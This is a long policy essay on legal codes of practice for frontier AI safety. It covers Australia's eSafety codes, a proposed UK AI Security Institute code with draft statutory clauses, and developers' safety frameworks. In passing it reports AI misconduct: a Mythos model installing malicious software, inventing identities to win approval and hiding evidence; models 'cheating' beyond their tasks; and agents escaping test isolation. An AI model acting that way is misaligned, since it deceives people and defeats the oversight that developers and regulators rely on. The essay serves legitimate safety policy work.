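| Five codes on illegal material | 11 April 2022 | 16 June 2023 | 16 December 2023 | 20 |
| Search code on illegal material | 11 April 2022 | 12 September 2023 | 12 March 2024 | 23 |
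| The Commissioner's two standards | 11 April 2022 | 21 June 2024 | 22 December 2024 | 32 |
| Search code on age-restricted material | 1 July 2024 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 18 |
| Six codes, including those on chatbots | 1 July 2024 | 9 September 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 20 |

Each total includes about six months between registration and the start date. All of these texts took less time to complete than EN 18286 but more than the EU's code.

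### Why the associations gave way

The Commissioner's power to replace a draft probably mattered most. When a minister can only approve a trade body's guidance, as under British tax law, a trade body that leaves out a costly precaution risks losing only the approval. The Australian associations risked a standard that they did not control and that exposed their members to penalties for a first breach. By 2025 they had also seen the Commissioner use the power. They amended their drafts within weeks of her June warning, and she did not have to refuse any code in that round.

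The test is vague, since "appropriate" leaves as much open as "reasonable". The Commissioner made it more definite by explaining beforehand what she wanted. eSafety published a paper with 11 policy positions in 2021 and examples of minimum measures in 2024. From these, the associations could tell fairly well which drafts would fail.

The regulator's published reasons let outsiders judge whether a refusal was fair. An industry association can ask a tribunal to review a refusal, so the reasons also had to be strong enough to withstand a challenge. Nobody can ask the tribunal to review a decision to register a code, so a children's charity that thinks a code is too weak can't challenge it there. This gives a cautious regulator a reason to register a draft it has doubts about.

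Australia's Parliament can strike down a standard written by the Commissioner, but not a code written by the industry. The Senate began an inquiry into the second search code in August 2025, two months after the code was registered. The Parliament of Australia report records 101 submissions and about 3,400 letters that appeared to come from a campaign. The committee made four recommendations, none of which would have changed the code. If a British court had to give weight to industry codes, the British Parliament should be able to reject those codes as well.

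### Objections from industry and campaigners

DIGI complained that the Commissioner's draft standards differed considerably from the codes and called the rationale for many of the differences unclear (DIGI, 2024). Some differences were inevitable, since she had refused two codes as too weak. But companies that offer several kinds of service have to follow both codes and standards, so she should have explained any difference that did not make users safer. Another trade body, the Australian Information Industry Association, argued that search engines need different rules from social media (Everingham, in *Search engines push back on ‘platform’ label in eSafety debate*).

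Mark Nottingham, an internet engineer, made the more serious criticism that the 2022 drafts heavily favoured large platforms over small businesses, community groups and individuals, who would have to follow the same codes. A regulator that looks only for weak rules may miss this form of capture, because strict rules can also suit a large company that already has the staff to comply.

Child-safety groups worried more that the drafts were too weak. The charity International Justice Mission supported the 2023 refusals (IJM Australia's *World-First Online Safety Codes Welcomed*, 2023). Civil-liberties groups feared that the later codes would go too far, because a search engine that checks ages must collect information about its users. Electronic Frontiers Australia asked senators for privacy by default and limits on the data companies collect (EFA's *Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety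 Code*). The Commissioner had to weigh privacy against child safety in both rounds, which is a political judgment as well as a technical one.

Australia may soon rely more on courts. In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) agreed to legislate a "digital duty of care", under which online services would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms. The registered codes are an obvious starting point for defining "reasonable steps".

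### A registered code for frontier AI

An AI regulator would often know less than the developers whose code it was assessing, but the Australian record is mildly encouraging. The drafters understood their products far better than eSafety did, yet the Commissioner noticed that their first drafts left out generative AI in search and companion chatbots. She could do this without inside knowledge because the companies had announced these products publicly.

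A less expert regulator could also have made her main argument against the storage code, since she only had to show that other companies already used the missing tool. An AI regulator could require each frontier developer to describe its precautions in confidence, and refuse a code that left out a precaution most of them already took. This would not catch a weakness that every developer shared.

eSafety also treated proven and unproven tools differently. It wanted storage services to use hash matching immediately, but accepted that tools for detecting new abuse images had often not been tested at scale, and asked companies only to invest in them. A code for frontier developers could likewise require secure test computers now, and funding for better ways to detect an agent that hides what it is doing.

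An AI regulator would find the power to replace a draft harder to use. The Commissioner knew what her storage standard would say before she refused the code. An AI regulator might see that a draft was weak without knowing how to write a better one, and the developers would realise this. Even the Commissioner needed almost 13 months to turn her refusals into registered standards. The regulator should publish a fallback text when it first requests a code, and bring it into force if the developers' draft fails. The fallback might be crude, but it would give the developers a good reason to write something better.

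Another problem is that a handful of frontier developers could quietly agree to leave out an expensive precaution. Such an agreement would be harder in Australia's associations, which have many members with different interests. The regulator could ask each developer for its own draft instead of a joint one. A developer that already took the precaution might include it, if only to make its competitors pay for it too.

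Australia's penalties for breaking a code would suit continuing failures, such as a chatbot that does not check ages, because a direction to comply can still prevent most of the harm. They would be little use after a single catastrophic accident, so a criminal offence would still be needed. In a trial for that offence, a registered code should be treated like EN 18286, as evidence rather than a presumption, because the defendant may have helped write it and the regulator may have missed its gaps.

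The regulator's published reasons could also be evidence. If a developer had argued against a precaution during the drafting, and its absence later led to serious harm, the developer could hardly claim that nobody had thought of it. Developers might become more guarded with the regulator as a result, which would be a real drawback. The court could reduce this problem by admitting the regulator's published reasons and the developer's formal reply, but not informal discussions about the draft.

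## An AI safety institute as author of the code

The Australian Commissioner assessed drafts written by people who understood the products better than her staff did. A government institute that tests AI models would start with more knowledge, and could write the code itself instead of waiting for the industry to draft it. The UK's AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate because it has examined models from several frontier developers before release. Parliament would create the offence, the institute would issue a code describing the precautions a careful developer takes, and a court would use that code to decide whether the procedures defence succeeds.

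Nobody appears to have put exactly this proposal to Parliament. The closest came in September 2026 from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee wanted a single independent body, set up by statute, that could write codes of practice and punish companies. A new body would have to hire the experts the institute already employs, which is a reason to consider giving the job to the institute instead.

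### A research body without powers

Rishi Sunak's government created the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. No Act of Parliament gave it any powers, and developers deal with it voluntarily, as the committee pointed out in a press release (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, reproduced by Wired-Gov). It cannot demand a model, stop a release or fine anyone. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet).

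In June 2026 the AI Security Institute reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests models before and after release, advises officials and funds outside research. When it finds a weakness, it tells the developer, who decides what to do about it.

In 2024 the institute declined to "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'" or take responsibility for release decisions, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election?* A code would approve procedures, not models, but a developer on trial would tell the jury that it had done what the institute asked.

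### Evidence of competence

The institute's red team attacks models to find their weaknesses. It got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to test the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

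In a later exercise, a Mythos model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and then tried to hide the evidence, all without being told to. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that the researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. The institute has also studied what it calls cheating, in which a model goes beyond its task or breaks its rules. Its research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

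This is good evidence that the institute can tell a strong safeguard from a weak one. It could also go further than the Australian Commissioner, because its own tests can reveal weaknesses that every developer shares. It could write a rule that no developer yet meets and give them all a deadline for meeting it.

The evidence is less convincing on the other subjects a code must cover, such as whether staff warnings reach the board or who inside a company can stop a release. The institute says it has privileged access to developers' methods, but its published work is mostly about models. It also runs its own dangerous tests, with many of the usual restrictions removed, so any rules it wrote on containing agents should apply to its own computers too.

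Speed is the other main argument for an institute code. The people who found a weakness could draft a rule against it immediately, without first explaining the problem to a standards committee. The code would still need consultation, so it could not follow a discovery within six days.

### Access and American permission

The usual objection is that the institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although American organisations had access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs that Anthropic had given the model to nobody outside the United States, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

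Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior US official explaining that "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

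On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the change. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

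The usual reply is to give the institute a legal right to test models. This could compel a reluctant developer that wanted to sell in Britain, but it could not override an American ban. A developer caught between the two governments might keep its model out of the country, leaving the institute to write rules for a generation of models it had never tested.

Parliament could instead let developers benefit from the code only if they let the institute test their models. A developer that refused could still defend itself in court, but could not rely on having followed the code. If a foreign government had forbidden the test, the developer should be able to offer equivalent results from that government's own testers. Requiring access would also make the institute less likely to soften a clause for fear of losing access, because a developer that refused would lose the benefit of the code.

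### Testing models and writing the rules

A developer may hesitate to volunteer embarrassing results if they could lead to a rule and later become part of a criminal case against it. The institute might also be slow to announce that a model was dangerous if the developer had followed the institute's code. Sunak defended independent testing by saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", and the same concern applies to an institute that tests its own rules.

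The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a new statutory regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks, pause risky training and block releases. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

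This division makes sense for enforcement, because an institute that could prosecute developers would find it much harder to get frank answers from them. The case for it is weaker when it comes to writing the code. A regulator without the institute's experts would probably copy the institute's advice, and the public would have more trouble finding out who had chosen each rule. It would be better for the institute to draft the code openly and for somebody else to enforce it. An outside auditor could then check every year whether the code was working.

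The institute also has close ties to the companies it tests. In June 2026 its chief technology officer was a former head of governance at OpenAI, and its scientific leaders included people who had run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience is a large part of the institute's value, but the institute should publish their financial interests and keep anyone with shares in a developer out of the drafting.

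### Ministers and the missing mandate

Ministers have already changed the institute a good deal without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. A minister's statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), described its focus as serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, rather than bias or freedom of speech. The minister said these security risks had always been its priority, but no law would have prevented a real change of direction.

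The move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 placed the institute in the same office as a new taskforce that promotes the use of AI for growth and in public services (*AI to power change at the heart of government*). A prime minister who wanted an American company to invest in Britain could ask for a gentler code, and nobody outside the building need find out. Reorganisation also threatens the institute's expertise. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when ministers reorganise departments at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

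A statute could make the institute a separate body, give its director a fixed term and require ministers to publish any instruction they gave it. Ministers would still control its budget, but they would have to apply pressure more openly.

Even with a statute, the institute would not have full democratic legitimacy. Its scientists can measure how often a model escapes from a test, but they have no special authority to decide how many escapes the public should tolerate. They could learn what other people think through consultation, though developers can afford to submit the longest replies. Parliament should therefore be able to reject the code.

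A yes-or-no vote is easier to defend for a short code that explains an offence Parliament has already debated in full than for the online safety powers, where Yan reports that critics disliked it. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer suggested that a committee of both Houses should take evidence on any AI bill before the government introduces it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The institute could publish a first draft of the code for that committee to examine alongside the bill.

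### Rules and principles

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that how detailed such a code should be depends on how well people understand a risk, whether a particular action would clearly reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and whether companies' interests match the public's. A specific rule is appropriate when the risk and the remedy are both clear. Otherwise, a rule may force companies to do something useless, and a broad principle is safer.

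They then ask who should supply the detail, and look for a body that has expertise and suitable incentives and can revise its text quickly. In 2024 they concluded that developers knew much more than regulators, and that regulators were better at assessing a company's practices than at prescribing them. They recommended starting with principles under close supervision, urgently building up regulators' expertise and adding rules over time.

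The institute has probably come further since then than most regulators. Their questions now give different answers for different precautions:

| Precaution | How clear the risk and the remedy are | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating the computers used to test agents | Fairly clear, since agents at several developers have broken out of tests | A rule, such as having outsiders attack the barrier before each new kind of test |
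| Reporting serious incidents | Clear, and easy to check from records | A rule with deadlines |
| Stopping users from misusing a model | The risk is clear, but methods of attack change quickly | A principle, with a minimum amount of expert testing that the institute revises often |
| Deciding which dangerous abilities should stop a release | Experts disagreed widely in 2024 about what safeguards each ability called for | A principle, under which each developer must defend its own limits |

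The last row follows Schuett and colleagues' conclusion that neither regulators nor standards bodies were ready to set these limits. It leaves the most important decision partly to the developers, which is uncomfortable. But it would be worse for the institute to set a number it had little reason to believe, because developers could rely on that number in court.

Their recommendations also assume that frontier developers can cope with uncertain regulation. This is reasonable when a breach leads only to a difficult meeting with a regulator, but less so when it can lead to a criminal conviction. A code for a criminal offence should therefore contain more rules than they recommended for regulation in general, if the institute can justify each one.

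The history of nuclear power shows the danger of too many rules. American regulators began with specific requirements for reactors, which were burdensome and did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. From the 1990s they moved towards principles. They did so even though they had started out knowing more than the industry, whereas an AI institute starts out knowing less.

### Where the UK stands

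Britain has no law on frontier AI, and the government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one. Not every regulator agreed that the law was inadequate. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

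Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one regulator could understand how every industry uses AI. They are probably right about hospitals and law firms, but whoever writes a code for the few companies that train frontier models would not need to understand every industry. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November and has apparently not appeared.

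Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, has also introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. It was due for its second reading on 13 November but had little chance without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

In August, Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing before release if regulation proved to be the right tool (ITPro's *Reports*). In his October speech, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The amendments would cover loss of control over AI and the reporting of serious incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

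Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. She noted that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an attack, such as operators of essential services (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). That would be a poor basis for a code, because the AI safety institute would learn what had happened to a hospital's computers but not necessarily why the developer's agent had attacked them.

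By late November, the Commons business committee had called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The committee had heard that developers set different safety limits and judge for themselves whether they meet them. It also wanted safeguards to apply during training and testing, which the July break-in at Hugging Face showed to be necessary. Neither committee's proposal is government policy.

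### The American centre and the White House accord

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has long written voluntary technical guidance. One organisation therefore already does both testing and standards writing. But the centre was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026, according to the New York Times report. The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate in that report, nearly nine times as much.

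The centre has a different advantage, since most frontier developers are American and the US government can influence who else sees their models. If Congress created an AI offence, the centre would be well placed to write the code but would need far more staff. California considered a public commission to set AI standards but dropped the idea.

The White House has relied on voluntary promises from companies instead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

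A prosecutor might still find the accord useful. If a signatory had no outside auditor when its system caused serious harm, it would have to explain why it had broken its public promise to have one. The accord would be less useful to a defendant whose test computers were insecure.

### Clauses for a British statute

A British Act could give the institute the job in five clauses:

*1. The Institute must issue a code on the precautions that developers of frontier models should take against serious harm. The code must state which of its provisions are rules and which are principles.*

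*2. Before it issues or revises the code, the Institute must publish a draft with its reasons, allow 60 days for comments and publish the developers' responses. The code takes effect unless either House of Parliament rejects it within 40 days.*

*3. If a developer proves that it followed a rule, the court presumes that its precautions against the risk addressed by that rule were reasonable. The presumption ends if the prosecution proves that the developer knew, or should have known, that they were not. Compliance with a principle is evidence only.*

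*4. The Institute must review the code every year and after any serious incident. It may issue an urgent rule without consultation, which lapses after six months.*

*5. Anyone affected by a provision may appeal to a tribunal on the ground that the provision is unlawful or that the Institute ignored important evidence. The provision stays in force until the tribunal decides.*

The first clause imposes a duty because a mere power might go unused. Under the second, an ordinary revision would take at least 100 days after the draft, which is slow for AI but far quicker than the process behind EN 18286. Developers may not want their responses published, so the institute should be able to remove details that would help an attacker.

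The third clause gives developers certainty only where the institute knew enough to write a rule. A presumption is easier to justify here than for EN 18286 or an industry code, because the defendant did not write the rule and it is specific enough for a jury to check.

Urgent rules raise a timing problem. Suppose agents at one company escape on 1 March and the institute issues an urgent rule on 15 March. A second developer whose agents escape by the same route on 10 March has broken no rule, although the court may still ask whether it had heard about the first accident. If its agents escape on 16 March instead, it has had only a day to comply. The institute should therefore give each urgent rule a start date and tell developers to stop the dangerous kind of test until then.

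The right of appeal is wider than Australia's, since a patients' group could argue that a rule was too weak, just as a developer could argue that it was too strict. The tribunal should send a faulty provision back to the institute instead of rewriting it, because its judges would know less about AI than the institute's staff.

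## Safety frameworks written by the developers

A code written by an AI safety institute would cover subjects that developers have already addressed in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. A developer charged with an offence like Slabe's would probably show the jury its framework first.

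### What a framework contains

Most frameworks consist of conditional promises. The company lists the kinds of harm that worry it most. For each, it sets a level of ability at which a model would become dangerous. It then tests its models against those levels and adds safeguards when a model reaches one. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

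| Element | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research |
| Example of a threshold | The model can automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical or biological weapon |
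| Safeguards at that threshold | Strong security during development, and protection against misuse before release | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with approval from the board and a company-created trust in some cases |

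Everyone in the last row works for the company or sits on a body it set up. The company also chooses the risk categories, and may leave out a risk that later materialises. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic's new policy removed its references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. Anthropic's models later broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

A framework may also cover only harms much larger than the one in the charge. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident that killed 200 people would fall below that threshold, although OpenAI says its wider safety measures address many smaller harms.

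### California's duty to publish and obey

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, made these voluntary texts compulsory from January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

- write a framework on ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally;
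- publish the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days;
- follow it.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the Act does not set thresholds or specify how strong safeguards must be. A developer that promised and completed two days of testing would have kept its promise just as well as one that promised and completed six weeks.

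The omission was probably deliberate. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar history. The legislature first passed a bill that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments apparently dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York does require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois legislators have pursued similar requirements in SB 315.

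A company could meet a duty of this kind without much thought. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, released a template with example wording and blanks to fill in, drawn mainly from the EU code and partly from California's SB 53. METR said it did not believe the text reduced risks to acceptable levels. Still, the California law gives a prosecutor a useful, dated public statement of what the company thought it ought to do.

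### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The policy now distinguishes between what the company will do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had committed to security good enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, but now lists it as a recommendation for the industry.

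Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests no longer gave clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.
- Governments had acted slowly, and political attention had shifted from safety to competitiveness.
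- A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on Anthropic's belief that if it stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

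In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Williams and Freund also disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. The earlier policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic also kept all its existing protections and promised regular risk reports. Williams and Freund remained concerned that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports.

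Anthropic deserves credit for its candour, but a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive is a poor benchmark for a criminal court. The new policy does commit Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong safety measures. That commitment would not apply if Anthropic were in a close race and even one competitor lacked such measures.

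Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through four more revisions by its 8 July edition. One strengthened the checks on management by letting the company's trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Another entitled at least 200 employees to a completely unredacted risk report, where previously everyone with regular clearance had been entitled to one. Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research twice and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company also added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the policy does not cover, which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

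### OpenAI's clause on competitors and its changes after July

OpenAI's framework has its own exception for competition. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to meet four conditions:

1. It confirms rigorously that the risks in the outside world have changed.
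2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective.

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards could prevent less severe harm once a rival's unprotected model had already made such harm more likely. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk on these grounds, though it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The public acknowledgement is a real safeguard. The fourth condition is weaker than it sounds, because a rival with no safeguards is easy to surpass. The third constrains OpenAI more, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met it. The company has apparently not announced any use of the clause.

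A more serious gap appeared in summer 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI had promised to halt further development at its highest level of danger, Critical, until it had specified suitable safeguards. The framework still did not specify them on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. The company therefore had to write its strictest standard when it already had the model and a strong commercial interest in releasing it.

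OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described the first changes. The company cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, the early evidence about Astra and the speed of its own research as its reasons. It required stronger isolation for computers that run code written by a model. It also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

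These precautions are substantial, but by 18 August some Astra training had continued or resumed under the new controls, while many other tasks remained paused. This was consistent with the promise to halt only if the new controls counted as the missing Critical safeguards, and OpenAI alone judged whether they did.

OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further measures, including a safety review before each stage and a ban on live internet access during frontier training. The company has apparently not published a new edition of the framework. A court asking what OpenAI had promised in autumn 2026 would have to read the framework alongside several blog posts.

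Outsiders also struggle to find out who applies a framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

### How the frameworks score

In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to manage them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies had failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, specify a level of ability at which they would pause development, or search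 systematically for unknown risks.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score only 52% even if, on each criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks.

The scores reflect what companies wrote, so a developer with excellent safeguards but a vague document would score badly. Standards from older industries may not all suit AI, and the scores predate the 2026 changes at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as documents. Its December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators and gave none of them more than a C+. The two assessments used different methods but rated the leading companies similarly low.

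### The tugs without working radios

If every developer is equally lax, a defendant can argue that it did what everyone else did. A US federal appeals court considered this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed forecasts that would have persuaded a careful master to seek shelter. Crews on other tugs had heard the forecasts.

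The tug owners argued that most of their competitors did not supply radios either. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but held that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A reliable receiver cost little and reduced an obvious danger, and the court held the owners liable.

*The T.J. Hooper* was a civil case and does not bind an English court, but English judges have followed similar reasoning. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), shipyard workers had lost their hearing because of noise at work. The judge held their employers liable for the period after 1963, when suitable ear protectors were on the market and employers should have known about them. He did not blame them for the earlier years, when the whole industry had ignored the noise and little protection was available.

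A court in an AI case could likewise ask whether the precaution was available and whether the developer knew, or should have known, that it was needed. Industry practice would then help the prosecution more than the defence. If one developer isolates its test computers, the others can hardly call isolation impractical, and even if none does, the jury can still ask what it would have cost. In *Walters v OpenAI*, the court mainly compared OpenAI with its competitors. A criminal court that did only that would repeat the tug owners' mistake of assuming that matching the rest of the industry was enough.

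This also limits the argument about competition. Anthropic may be right that one company cannot afford to defend itself against the best state hackers while its rivals spend nothing. But a developer doesn't need its rivals' cooperation to disconnect a test from the internet or read its own alerts. A court should give the competitive argument some weight for defenses against state hackers and almost none for precautions like these.

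### The reward for promising little

California punishes a developer for breaking its own framework. If Parliament made that breach a crime, a developer's safest response would be to promise less. As an invented example, suppose each promise in a framework carries a 2% chance of an accidental lapse in any year, and that lapses are independent. A developer that makes *n* promises then has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of at least one lapse in a year, which is 18% for ten promises and 64% for 50. The more detailed framework would probably protect the public better, yet its developer would be more than three times as likely to commit the offence.

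Anthropic's record suggests that this worry is justified. In 2024 the company admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days later than its policy allowed, and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It responded partly by tracking such gaps more closely and partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have produced better tests. But if a three-day delay with no legal penalty led Anthropic to loosen a rule, the threat of conviction would lead developers to loosen many more.

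Both companies have also separated their legal promises from their more ambitious ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet the baseline requirements of California's Act and the EU code, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. One innocent reason for the separation is that the voluntary policies define risk differently from California's Act, whose definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. Even so, a breach of the more demanding document may have no legal consequence unless it also makes the company's public statements misleading.

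An offence based on harm, like Slabe's, avoids much of this problem. A developer that promised two days of testing could not win an acquittal just by proving that it tested for two days, because the court would ask whether two days was reasonable. The framework should count as evidence of what the developer knew and thought necessary. A developer that departed from it should be able to explain why, and a lapse that had nothing to do with the harm should not matter. The court should also look at earlier editions. If a company weakened a promise a month before an accident that the promise might have prevented, the jury should hear the company's reasons.

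Developers would still have some incentive to write vaguely, because a prosecutor can quote a specific promise more easily than a general one. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the 2025 text was not much of a commitment because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. A lawyer advising a developer under threat of prosecution would probably recommend that kind of wording, so someone outside the company has to set a minimum.

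### What developers do better, and what a public floor could keep

Developers have the best claim to write the details of their safety frameworks. They know how their models behave, what their staff have warned about and which safeguards are practical. OpenAI's new monitoring system, for example, inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. An outside committee could not easily have designed that system or known what it would cost.

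Developers also update their safety rules much faster than anybody else. OpenAI announced its new controls about five weeks after the July break-in, and Anthropic issued five editions of its policy in under five months. The bribery guidance has apparently not changed in 15 years. But speed is an advantage only when the text improves. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a new edition as late as the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of a weaker promise until it applies.

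A public floor, meaning a short list of minimum precautions set by law or by a body such as the AI Security Institute, could preserve most of these advantages. It might require every developer to keep dangerous tests off the live internet and to have people who did not build the barrier try to break through it before the tests begin. Each developer would choose the software, monitors and attackers, and could add any other precautions its models needed. OpenAI says that it trains frontier models without live internet access, so at least one developer could meet the first requirement at once.

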